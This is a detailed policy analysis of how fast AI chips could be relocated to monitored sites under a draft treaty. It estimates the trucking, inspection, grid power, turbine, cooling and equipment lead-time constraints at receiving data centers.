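NERSC, the US Energy Department's computing center in Berkeley, California, has moved supercomputers twice with much more preparation. In 2000 it moved several systems to a new building in Oakland after more than a year of planning and months of construction, and NERSC (2000) reported that they were down for less than a week. Fifteen years later it moved back to Berkeley. The process of moving its Edison supercomputer began in the fall of 2015, and the physical move took one week, according to insideHPC's *Time-lapse Video* (2016).

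Edison had 30 cabinets with 5,586 computing nodes (NERSC, 2019), so the crew averaged about four cabinets a day. Twitter's movers shifted more than 50 times as many a day. Without crew sizes, these rates are a poor measure of worker productivity, but they suggest that carefully moving a tightly connected machine is much slower than clearing out ordinary racks. NERSC also knew exactly where its machines were going and had built the room for them. The draft treaty's 120 days leave no time for a year of planning, so the planning would have to be done before the agreement took effect.

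### The dip at Colossus 1

A more recent case looks at first like a large transfer of AI chips between two data centers in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline of the SpaceX data center of that name, lists its capacity as 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025, 209,000 in September and 276,000 in November. During the dip, a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips appeared at Colossus 2. The drop of 67,000 H100-equivalents would be about 27,000 GB200s, close to the 30,000 that Colossus 1 had received in July.

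The evidence suggests, however, that the estimate fell because of changes to cooling and power. Satellite images from September showed that the operator had removed some of the chillers while building large cooling towers, and that the third substation did not appear to be connected to the building. Epoch AI sizes sites partly by this equipment, so its estimates can fall even if no chips are removed. Its estimate of the site's IT power also fell, from 340 to 268 megawatts. The timeline lists no removal of chips. The estimate for Colossus 1 recovered in November, while the one for Colossus 2 stayed at 278,000 H100-equivalents into January. If chips had been transferred, SpaceX would therefore have had to replace them at Colossus 1 within weeks. This is possible, but nothing in the record suggests it.

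The two sites are better evidence of how fast a building can take deliveries. Colossus 1 went from 25,000 to 100,000 H100s in 22 days in 2024, or 3,400 chips a day. In eight-chip servers, that is about 11 truckloads a day. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records another 220,000 GB300 chips between early April and mid-June 2026, or 44 racks a day, which would fill four trucks. These rates are rough because some of the hardware may have arrived before the period began, but a busy loading dock could handle either.

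### Damage and insurance

There is no good public figure for how often AI servers break in transit. The handling rules show that manufacturers worry about static electricity, bent connectors, leaks and leftover coolant. As a placeholder, we can use 2%, the share of trays that Lenovo recommends keeping as spares for ordinary repairs. At that rate, 2,500 servers in the reference batch, holding 20,000 chips, would break. Technicians could probably repair most of them by replacing a power supply or a fan. The rest would stay in the inventory under the draft's rule on broken chips.

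Insuring the batch's $30 billion of chips at a premium of 0.2% would cost $60 million, a minor expense in a program of this size. Limits on the insured value per truck are a bigger concern because they would affect loading. An insurer that refused to cover more than $20 million per truck would limit each load to five GB300 racks and raise the number of truckloads from about 510 to 1,110. Governments could avoid this by covering losses themselves, which seems fair if they ordered the move. They would also have reason to track the trucks, since a full load of racks is worth stealing and could be used for about six days to complete a training run of the size the draft bans.

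### Notice, observers and borders

The draft's 14-day notice period delays the first shipments but does not limit how many can leave each day if owners file early. If 45,000 small clusters moved in the 106 days left after the first two weeks, the agency would have to approve about 425 transfers a day and would have about 6,000 notices pending at any time. Officials could approve routine moves in batches.

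The delay is most awkward for clusters found late. MIRI's schedule gives authorities until day 100 to find the clusters above 100 H100-equivalents. If the owner of one found that day gave notice at once, the chips could leave on day 114, six days before the deadline. The notice period also lets a dishonest owner know exactly when the truck will come, which makes the seals from the first visit more important.

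Requiring inspectors to watch every departure could limit daily throughput much more. Suppose they can watch 100 departures a day and no truck may leave without them. If each departure is a full trailer, 32,000 chips leave daily and removing the reference batch takes 31 days. If each is an average small cluster of 97 chips, it takes 103 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids much of this delay because it gives inspectors only the opportunity to observe, so an approved truck could leave without one. Inspectors could then rely on seals and custody records, check serial numbers at the receiving site and ride along with a random sample of loads.

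Moving hardware across borders would add paperwork that the treaty only partly removes. The draft sets a presumption of approval for transfers between member countries and a presumption of denial for transfers to countries outside the agreement. Both governments in a cross-border move have to coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the agency. The text has no provision stating that this approval replaces national export licenses or customs clearance. STAT Times, an air cargo publication, notes that much of the AI hardware moving by air is already export-controlled. A country with a 20% import tax could also charge $1.9 million on a truckload of H100 servers, even though the owner had not sold them.

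Governments could issue a general license and a tax exemption for approved transfers in advance. Without these, border controls could delay more chips than any shortage of trucks would. Reuters found 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission after they had completed most of their journey.

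## Electric power at the receiving sites

Carriers could deliver a million chips within a few weeks, but a new high-voltage grid connection usually takes years. The speed of a consolidation program therefore depends mostly on how much power the receiving sites already have or will soon have.

### How much power the chips need

Two formulas convert a number of chips into a demand for electricity:

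- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power includes each chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and fans around it. The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI bases it on expert advice and Nvidia's design for the GB200 NVL72. Epoch AI's peak PUE values are 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. These are slightly higher than the average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

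NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. For the reference batch, this gives:

- IT power: 1,000,000 × 1.275 kilowatts × 1.14 = 1.45 gigawatts;
- facility power: 1.45 × 1.2 = 1.74 gigawatts at a hyperscaler's site, or 1.45 × 1.4 = 2.03 gigawatts elsewhere.

The chips account for only 0.7 gigawatts of this total. The total is somewhat high, since servers rarely draw their maximum rated power. Multiplying the chips' power by 1.74, Epoch AI's general multiplier, gives 1.22 gigawatts of IT power instead.

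The table applies the same method to the three versions of the program. It counts every chip from a small cluster as an H100. For chips from larger sites, it uses 1 kilowatt of IT power per H100-equivalent, rounded from the figure for the projected stock at the end of 2026 (30 gigawatts × 1.74 ÷ 53 million = 0.98 kilowatts).

| | Chips moved | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference batch | 1 million | 1.45 GW | 1.7–2.0 GW |
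| A: clusters under 1,000 | 4.4 million | 6.4 GW | 7.7–9.0 GW |
| B: A plus mid-size sites | 8.2 million | 12.5 GW | 15–17.5 GW |
| B with a fifth of large-site capacity in mixed use | 13.5 million | 21 GW | 25–29 GW |
| C: everything into 40 campuses | 20 million | 32 GW | 39–45 GW |

Even version A needs 70 to 80% of New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Version A's IT power could be from 3.3 to 14.5 gigawatts, because nobody knows how many small clusters there are. Version C would add an average of 0.8 gigawatts of IT power to each of the 40 campuses, nearly as much as Colossus 2 has.

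### Old chips in new buildings

In November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It raised its estimate of the site's capacity shortly afterward. The H100s in the reference batch need 1.45 kilowatts each, 1.7 times as much for the same computing capacity. Nvidia's slowed-down H20 needs about 4.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (400 watts × 1.74 ÷ 0.15).

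Version A would therefore strain the receiving sites more than the added computing suggests. It would add about 10% to the computing capacity of the sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents but 15% to their power demand (6.4 ÷ 42.5 gigawatts).

It also makes new buildings for old chips a poor investment. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power to build, plus $26 billion for the servers and network inside. On those figures:

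- A new building for the reference batch costs 1.45 × $12 billion = $17.4 billion.
- A new building for the same capacity at Colossus 2's efficiency costs 0.85 × $12 billion = $10.2 billion, and new hardware to fill it costs 0.85 × $26 billion = $22.1 billion.

Housing a relocated H100 in a new building would thus cost about $17,400, more than half the cost of new hardware and a building to put it in. The old chips would also use more electricity, adding about $380 million a year for the batch at full load and $60 per megawatt-hour, a low price for large American industrial customers. These figures are rough averages because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to all hardware, but the gap is wide enough that governments should look for existing space before they build any.

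### How a site gets its electricity

A large data center usually gets a grid connection in five steps:

1. **Study.** The developer tells the grid operator how much power it wants and where. Engineers then model whether the grid can carry the extra load safely and which lines or substations need upgrading.
2. **Agreement.** A contract sets the maximum draw, the starting date and who pays for the upgrades. It also determines whether the supply is firm or the operator may cut it when the grid is short of power.
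3. **Substation.** Crews run a high-voltage line to the site and build a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear (a set of breakers and switches) isolates a circuit when something fails or needs repair.
4. **Distribution inside the site.** Electricians install smaller transformers, batteries that bridge short interruptions, and backup generators.
5. **Energizing.** The utility and the operator test the equipment and raise the load in stages.

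The first step alone can take a long time because so many developers have applied. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting to connect grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, so these projects can't all be built, but the grid operator still has to study them.

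### Waiting times in 2026

The IEA's worldwide figures for connections, transformers and turbines appear below, with local figures where they differ.

| | Typical wait | Local figures |
|---|---|---|
| New grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | About 8 years in London and 10 in Amsterdam |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years | Up to 4 years in the United States |
| Switchgear | Over a year | – |
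| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Buyers everywhere use the same few makers |

The London and Amsterdam figures, which Archdesk attributes to the property firm JLL, are for a new 50-megawatt site. Such a site would house only about 25,000 to 29,000 H100s. The switchgear figure is the weakest because its only source is a listing of "60+ weeks" in Enki AI's *Grid Component Shortages*. It is at least consistent with the manufacturer GE Vernova (2026), which told investors that its switchgear orders would keep revenue growing for several years.

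Estimated waits for power transformers vary with size and country. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest. American buyers seem to wait longer. A 2025 Wood Mackenzie survey, cited in Power Magazine, found an average wait of 128 weeks, and PwC analysts quoted in pv magazine (2026) say high-capacity units can take up to four years. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the United States imported 80% of its power transformers in 2025, so foreign demand and tariffs also affect the wait.

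Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that American supplies of transformers and related equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030, according to *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that data centers might cause up to two-thirds of this shortage, and that the supply of transformers could fall a quarter short of demand if trade were disrupted.

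Few comparable waiting times are available for China and the Gulf. In China, power may not be the main obstacle. The IEA reports that senior officials have warned against overinvestment in data centers and that developers have recently canceled many projects. Some of the canceled sites might already have a grid connection. A Chinese program might therefore find space more easily than an American one, although its older, slower chips would need more power for the same computing capacity.

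Planned sites in the Gulf are many times larger than the existing ones. The IEA counts almost 10 gigawatts of projects across the Middle East, mostly at a very early stage. Gulf developers normally have plenty of gas nearby, but they have to wait for turbines, as developers elsewhere do. GE Vernova named Qatar among the countries where it had just signed new orders. The 2026 conflict in the region also damaged Qatar's gas facilities at Ras Laffan, and few governments would want to gather their chips in the Gulf until the conflict is over.

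These waits apply to someone who joins the queue today, and a government could put receiving sites at the front. Version A would need roughly 9 gigawatts of transformer capacity, or 13.5 with 50% extra for spares. Rystad expects factories opening in 2026 to be able to make nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (very roughly, 200 gigawatts) of transformers a year, and version A would need about 7% of that, including spares. Diverting these transformers would take them from other customers, such as hospitals or power plants. Manufacturers also build large transformers for a particular voltage and site, so a diverted one may not suit a receiving site.

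Governments could also ask for non-firm connections, which require a site to cut its demand when the grid is short. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* recommends that grid operators explore these connections and faster approval for data centers that agree to them. Projects totaling over 2,500 gigawatts are stuck in grid queues worldwide, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. Non-firm connections would suit receiving sites unusually well, because the draft treaty already requires these sites to be able to power down their chips on demand, and the same controls could serve the grid operator.

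### Turbines and batteries on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection sometimes generate their own power, usually from natural gas. Some of the largest AI sites start this way and draw more from the grid later. Epoch AI expects Stargate Abilene to do so (*What you need to know about AI data centers*).

A site that relies on its own turbines needs more generating capacity than its demand, because an individual turbine is typically available 85 to 95% of the time, while data centers aim for at least 99.999%. The IEA calculates that a 1-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to match the grid's reliability. At that ratio, the reference batch, at 1.74 gigawatts, would need 2.3 to 3.0 gigawatts. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, shipped 3 gigawatts of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026.

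Those turbines already have buyers. GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract in July, including 63 gigawatts of reservations, and expected to be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of the year. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of its largest models, according to Jaffe (2026). The leading makers can produce 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, so the combined 220 gigawatts is about four years of work. Siemens may be able to deliver somewhat sooner, since S&P Global reported that it was "booked out" only until fiscal 2028, though slots for the next two years were filling fast.

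Turbines alone also respond too slowly for AI work, because thousands of chips can start or stop a calculation together. The IEA cites one block of a data center whose power demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Batteries have to absorb such swings. They can also cover a short outage, but they don't replace a power plant.

The IEA doubts that on-site gas will prove faster than the grid for most projects. It tracked 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants by satellite and found that construction had not started on three-quarters of the capacity as of February 2026. On-site gas power also costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour at 85% availability, at least three times the cheapest American grid price. A receiving site could reduce this cost somewhat by accepting more interruptions, which would be reasonable for research computing but not for a service that a hospital relies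 on.

### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that the large American sites it tracked take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. The lower end is probably optimistic. The times were partly forecasts, since Epoch AI published them in November 2025 and expected the first of these sites to pass 1 gigawatt in 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to pass 1 gigawatt in February 2026. The site probably missed that date, because in January it still had only 278,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what it had by November.

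Smaller first phases open sooner. According to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, Colossus 2 reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana.

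An empty building would also take too long to equip. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, for the interior work, racks and network. If power or cooling equipment is still missing after 150 days, it assumes a longer delay. Under the 150-day assumption, a building whose roof was finished on the day the treaty took effect would start operating a month after the treaty's 120-day deadline.

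### What made Colossus 1 fast

Colossus 1 in Memphis holds the speed record. In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online there in 122 days "from start to finish", in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). That is almost exactly the time the treaty allows, but for only a tenth of the reference batch. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* also gives a figure of 19 days, which can only cover the final stage, after most of the construction.

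Several things saved time:

- xAI took over a vacant Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to put up a building.
- It ran the chips on gas turbines while it waited for the grid. Aerial photographs later showed 35 of them, with a combined capacity of 420 megawatts according to the infrastructure company Introl, in *xAI's Memphis Colossus*.
- It built a 150-megawatt substation in 97 days, a job that Introl says normally takes two and a half years.
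- It installed Tesla batteries, with 150 megawatts of them as backup once the substation was running.

xAI says it then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in about 92 days (Data Center Frontier, *xAI's AI Factories*). By Epoch AI's dates, the site took 168 days to go from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. xAI may have counted only from the start of the second phase, but a planner should use the longer figure.

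One company could do this once because it found an empty factory and enough spare turbines. Version A would need 22 sites of 200,000 H100s each. At 420 megawatts of turbines per site, that comes to 9.2 gigawatts, almost half of GE Vernova's current annual output. Governments could requisition turbines from other customers, but they would also have to find 22 suitable buildings near gas pipelines, with neighbors who would tolerate the exhaust. The turbines in Memphis drew plenty of criticism.

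### Room at existing sites

Existing data centers rarely use all the power they could draw. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database in November 2026 had a combined facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, but such sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their capacity. The Electric Power Research Institute, cited by the IEA, found averages of 75% at the hyperscale sites it studied and 57% at smaller shared facilities.

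The 96 sites therefore have a nominal 3.9 to 7.8 gigawatts to spare, which would cover at least half of version A, but much of this is unavailable because average use is lower than peak use. Some chips are idle or under repair at any moment, and the owner expects to switch them on again. Operators also need a margin for sudden swings in power use. If they could safely release a quarter of the nominal spare power, it could supply 560,000 to 1.1 million H100s at 1.74 kilowatts each, or about one reference batch. This power would be available within weeks wherever the halls also had enough cooling and space for the servers.

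New sites may have more spare capacity, because operators often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building gradually. But the owner has usually ordered chips for the empty halls already, so the capacity is available only until those chips arrive.

### Halls meant for new chips

The largest source of power is the capacity that companies are preparing for chips they have not yet received. The IEA expects the world to add about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. Version A's servers draw 5.6 gigawatts (4.4 million × 1.275 kilowatts), which is about what the world would add in 100 days, or in 60 days at the faster growth projected for late 2026.

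Governments could get this space by stopping the production of new chips, or at least deliveries to unmonitored buyers. The benefit would be delayed because chips already sold but not yet running would fill the first halls to open. Powering those chips first makes sense because they do more computing per kilowatt. If installation takes one quarter, relocated chips could start moving in around day 92 and would all have power between day 150 and day 195. If it takes two quarters, the last would have power between day 245 and day 290. Both schedules would miss the treaty's deadline but are far quicker than waiting for new connections.

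The calculation assumes that builders would keep working at the same pace. They might not, since few companies would finish a hall with no new chips to put in it. To keep them building, a government would have to guarantee the rent before owners canceled their equipment orders and gave up their places in the grid queue.

Sites under construction are the most promising of these because their developers have often already secured power. A 2025 IEA analysis found that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data center capacity planned through 2030, so most of it probably faces no such delay. In the United States, 21 large AI data centers were under construction in mid-2026, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026). All but two are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Inspectors and technicians could reach them easily, but their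 locations conflict with MIRI's suggestion of gradually moving some large clusters away from population centers.

### Capping power and retiring chips

Operators can also use software to limit the chips' power draw. Limiting each H100 to 500 watts instead of 700, for example, would cut the reference batch's IT power by 0.2 gigawatts, or 14%. The chips would run more slowly, but usually by a smaller percentage, because the last bit of speed takes the most energy.

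The hosts' own chips could also run at lower power. A 10% cut in IT power at the 99 sites now in Epoch AI's database would free 1.57 gigawatts, enough for the whole reference batch. Those sites hold about 17 million H100-equivalents, so a million relocated H100s would make up for the lost computing only if the cut slowed the hosts' chips by less than 6%. Hyperscalers would want compensation even if the relocated chips made up for the loss.

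Retiring the old chips would save more power. An owner could hand in a server for destruction and receive the right to use equal computing capacity on newer chips at a monitored site. At Colossus 2's efficiency, replacing all of version A's capacity this way would take 3.7 gigawatts of IT power (4.4 million × 0.85 kilowatts) instead of 6.4. The new hardware would cost about $97 billion (3.7 × $26 billion), although some of it could be chips that hyperscalers had already ordered.

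The H20s are the clearest candidates for retirement. The 1.5 million in Epoch AI's January table need about 1 gigawatt of IT power, while modern chips with the same total computing capacity would need less than 0.2 gigawatts. But most H20s are in China, where companies would be better off keeping them if American export rules stop them from buying efficient replacements.

### Power freed at the old sites

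Moving servers between sites on the same grid requires little or no new generating capacity. Shutting down a server at its old site frees the power it used there, and the same power stations could supply it at the new site, apart from differences in cooling and transmission losses.

The problem is delivering power to the receiving site. Removing an average small cluster of 97 H100s frees 141 kilowatts of IT power on a local circuit that serves a university or an office building. The receiving site may need hundreds of megawatts from one high-voltage substation. Forty-five thousand small reductions elsewhere don't enlarge that substation or the lines leading to it, and the small transformers at the old sites can't replace a large one. A connection agreement covers a particular place, so a hospital can't transfer its unused allowance to a data center in another state.

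If the old and new sites are on different grids, even the generating capacity freed at the old site may be of no use to the new one. Texas, for example, has its own grid with limited links to its neighbors. Moving servers from Houston to Ohio would free supply on the Texas grid but add demand to a different one.

Clearing a larger site frees a more useful amount of power. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents leaves behind about 5 megawatts and a working substation or a share of one. In version B, governments would clear about 2,100 such mid-size sites and abandon 6.1 gigawatts of already-connected IT power, then look for the same amount elsewhere. Some of the emptied sites could take in chips from small clusters nearby, but it would be simpler to register the mid-size sites in place and pay for the extra inspectors.

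## Cooling, floor loading and fit between hardware and building

A receiving site can have spare power and still be unable to run a relocated chip. Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove from where the server stands. The largest source of power is the halls that companies are preparing for new chips, but many of these are designed for liquid-cooled racks, and the small clusters that would have to move contain mostly air-cooled H100 servers.

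### How a hall removes heat

Most data centers are cooled with air. Units along the walls blow cold air into the aisle in front of the racks, and the servers' fans pull it over the chips and push it out at the back. The warm air returns to the wall units, which usually pass its heat to a loop of chilled water. NVIDIA (2023) asks for at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt, or about 45 for one eight-chip H100 server. Rahkonen (2025), in the Uptime Institute guide *AI and cooling*, puts the limit of cooling with wall units at 20 to 25 kilowatts per rack, or 10 to 15 in older halls.

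A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator on the back of the rack. Chilled water runs through it and cools the exhaust air before the air enters the room. The servers need no changes, so operators can add these doors to an existing hall if they can run water pipes to the racks. Supermicro's *Rear Door Heat Exchanger* has a capacity of up to 50 kilowatts, and AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* gives a limit of 80 kilowatts in some cases.

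Direct liquid cooling takes the heat from the chips themselves. Google (2025) describes the usual sequence:

1. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, sends liquid to the rack.
2. Pipes in the rack divide the liquid among the servers.
3. The liquid flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks mounted on the chips, and picks up their heat.
4. It returns to the CDU, which passes the heat to the building's own water without mixing the two liquids.

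The building's water then carries the heat to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers outside. Dry coolers are large radiators that use outdoor air.

Cold plates typically leave 5 to 30% of the heat for air to remove. In a 130-kilowatt rack, 30% is 39 kilowatts, which is too much for wall units alone, so Rahkonen expects such racks to need rear-door coolers as well. In racks of around 150 kilowatts and above, liquid has to remove almost all the heat.

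A hall without a suitable water supply can house liquid-cooled racks by using sidecars, cabinets that cool the liquid with room air. According to *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026), Google's version handles 60 kilowatts per rack, and technicians can install it one rack at a time. Supermicro offers larger liquid-to-air systems of 180 and 240 kilowatts. All of these systems release heat into the room, so the hall's air system still has to remove it.

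### The racks of 2026

NVIDIA prefers to put four H100 servers in a rack, which then draws 41 kilowatts. It considers two servers per rack the practical maximum in an ordinary air-cooled hall, which would double the number of racks needed for the reference batch to 62,500.

The newest systems need far more cooling per rack:

- Supermicro lists the GB200 NVL72 at 125 to 135 kilowatts.
- NVIDIA plans for up to 227 kilowatts for its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72.
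- Google's Ironwood draws 10 megawatts for 9,216 chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Divided among 144 racks, that is 69 kilowatts each.
- Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* draws about 100 kilowatts per cabinet of 64 chips.

Nvidia still sells air-cooled servers, including the eight-chip B300. Four of these together draw about 56 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, so some halls now under construction will have strong air cooling.

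| Hardware | Rack power | Ordinary air-cooled hall | Air-cooled hall with rear doors | Liquid-cooled hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 10–41 kW | 1 or 2 servers per rack | 4 per rack | Only with more air cooling |
| B300 servers | 14–56 kW | 1 per rack | 3 per rack | Only with more air cooling |
| Google Ironwood | about 69 kW | No | No | Yes, with Google's own support racks |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | about 100 kW | No | No | Yes, with some air cooling |
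| GB200 NVL72 | 125–135 kW | A few racks, with liquid-to-air units | A few racks, with liquid-to-air units | Yes, with some air cooling |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | up to 227 kW | No | No | Yes, if the pipes and power feeds are large enough |

Huawei's cabinet performs 58,800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about as many as 30 H100s. It produces 3.4 kilowatts of heat per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.7 for a GB200 rack (130 kilowatts ÷ 180 H100-equivalents). A Chinese site full of these cabinets would therefore need almost five times as much cooling as an American site with the same computing capacity in GB200s.

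### Floors, doors and voltage

A rack with four H100 servers weighs 0.68 tonnes. A GB200 NVL72 weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, and Huawei's cabinet weighs 1.7 tonnes. Supermicro lists the GB200 rack's footprint as 0.6 by 1.07 meters, so the rack puts about 2.1 tonnes on each square meter, twice as much as the H100 rack.

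Many older halls have a raised floor, made of removable panels over a space for cables and cold air. On these floors, the load under each foot of the rack matters most. NVIDIA puts that load at 226 kilograms for a four-server rack, a third of the rack's weight. A third of a GB200 rack's weight would be about 450 kilograms. AMD considers raised floors increasingly impractical only for racks above 6,500 pounds (2.9 tonnes). By that standard a raised floor can hold any of these racks, but the floor and the route from the loading dock may need reinforced panels.

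The GB200 rack is also 2.24 meters tall, too tall for an ordinary door of about 2.1 meters, and removing the trays doesn't make the cabinet shorter. Low ceilings can also be a problem, because liquid-cooled halls usually have a concrete floor and carry their pipes, power and network cables above the racks.

H100 servers run on 200 to 240 volts of alternating current, which almost any older data center can supply but newer halls may not. In a three-phase supply, the voltage between one phase and neutral is the supply voltage divided by 1.73. A 415-volt supply therefore gives 240 volts and China's 380-volt supply gives 220, so both suit an H100. The reference design for Vera Rubin uses 480 volts, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). This gives 277 volts, which is too high for an H100 without a transformer. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* reports that Nvidia's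 next rack, Kyber, will move to 800 volts of direct current, which would make the mismatch worse.

### Pipes, coolant and network cables

Liquid-cooled hardware has to match a building's pipes as well as its cooling capacity. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists two coolant distribution units for the same rack. The one that fits inside the rack handles 200 kilowatts and connects to the building's water through 1-inch couplings, while the one that stands in the row handles 1,350 kilowatts and uses 5-inch clamps. A hall with pipes for one needs new fittings, and perhaps new pipes, to take the other.

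Dirt can block the narrow channels in a cold plate. Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2026) lists a CDU that filters out particles down to 25 microns. Nvidia's Rubin systems use three parts water to one part propylene glycol, while Google's sidecar accepts either that mixture or purified water. Because coolants differ, a technician who connects a relocated rack has to know which one it used before.

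Network cables limit how far apart the servers can be. An H100 server can be at most 50 meters of cable from its first network switch, and NVIDIA recommends 30. Patch panels don't extend the limit. This restricts the simplest remedy for weak cooling, leaving gaps between racks. In NVIDIA's example, a group of racks produces 358 kilowatts of heat in an area with only 260 kilowatts of cooling. Spreading the racks out solves the problem but requires longer cables. A cluster of 12 servers can easily stay within 30 meters, but a cluster of several hundred might not.

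### 10,000 H100s in a liquid-cooled hall

Ten thousand H100s come in 1,250 servers and need 14.5 megawatts of IT power. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* is a design for a hall with three clusters of 1,152 chips each, in 48 racks altogether. Two such halls have enough power for the H100s, with about half a megawatt to spare.

The two halls don't have enough air cooling. If air removes 20% of the heat in the original design, it can remove 3 megawatts, enough for about 2,100 of the H100s. Removing the other 11.5 megawatts requires new equipment. The halls are also short of space. At four servers per rack, the H100s fill 313 racks, and switches, storage and management need about 78 more, while the design has 96.

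Rear-door radiators are the natural solution because the halls already have water pipes, but the water may be too warm. Vera Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, and a CDU like GIGABYTE's supplies coolant 4 degrees warmer than the building's water, so that water could be at 41°C. An H100 server needs intake air no warmer than 30°C, and a radiator full of 41°C water can't cool air to that temperature. A hall that relies on dry coolers would therefore need chillers. Schneider's GB300 design already has chillers, which are meant to supply fairly warm water but could probably run colder, with less capacity.

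The largest chillers in Trane's list remove 850 tons, or about 3 megawatts, so cooling 11.5 megawatts takes four of them and a spare. Operators rarely publish conversion costs, but the cost of a new building gives a rough upper limit. Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026), a report by a construction consultancy, puts equipment with long delivery times at 35 to 40% of the capital cost of such projects. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt, that share is at most $4.8 million per megawatt, and it includes electrical equipment. Cooling equipment for 11.5 megawatts should therefore cost less than $55 million, or $5,500 per chip, before installation.

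In the United States, chillers take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Installing and testing them would take another two months, so the hall would be ready in 8 to 11 months. Until then, the 2,100 chips that the existing air system can cool could run, if the voltage were compatible.

### 10,000 liquid-cooled chips in an older hall

Ten thousand GB200 chips fill 139 racks. At 130 kilowatts each, the racks draw 18.1 megawatts, and switches and storage bring the total to 20.6 megawatts. Rahkonen notes that the vast majority of data-center racks still draw well below 10 kilowatts. An older site would need the power and cooling of about 2,000 such racks to support these 139, which would leave most of its floor empty.

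The quick method is to put a liquid-to-air unit beside each rack. It needs no new pipes, but each rack releases as much heat as 13 ordinary ones into a small part of the room. This could work for a handful of racks spaced well apart. For all 139, the operator would have to convert the hall:

- **Liquid loop.** If cold plates remove 80% of the racks' heat, the CDUs have to handle 14.5 megawatts. That takes 11 units of 1,350 kilowatts, or 14 with spares, as well as pipes, filters and leak detectors.
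- **Remaining air cooling.** The other 20% is 26 kilowatts per rack, slightly more than wall units can manage, so most racks would need rear doors.
- **Power.** Electricians have to bring 130 kilowatts to places that were wired for 10.
- **Floor.** The racks need stronger panels and a strong enough route from the dock.

An older air-cooled hall with chilled water is easier to convert to liquid cooling than a warm-water hall is to convert to air. Its water is more than cold enough for cold plates, so an operator could redirect it from the wall units to the CDUs and might not need new chillers. Some older halls use refrigerant or outside air instead, and they would need a complete water system.

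With the same ceiling as before, the equipment would cost up to 20.6 × $4.8 million = $99 million, compared with $247 million for a new building. The cooling parts inside the racks would arrive with the racks. Morgan Stanley estimates that these parts are worth about $50,000 per rack in the similar GB300, according to TechRadar's *Got a spare $50,000*.

The new power distribution units could take longest. Linesight reports lead times of somewhat over 30 to 40 weeks for most standard electrical equipment in the Americas, so this hall would take about 9 to 11 months, again including two months for installation.

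### Waiting for chillers and CDUs

The draft treaty's 120 days are about 17 weeks. Most cooling equipment takes longer than that to arrive:

| Equipment | Lead time in 2026 | Arrival if ordered on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-handling units, US and Canada | about 24 weeks | day 168 |
| Most other cooling equipment, US and Canada | 26–40 weeks | days 182–280 |
| Factory-built cooling modules, US and Canada | about 38 weeks | day 266 |
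| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers worldwide | 20–43 weeks | days 140–301 |

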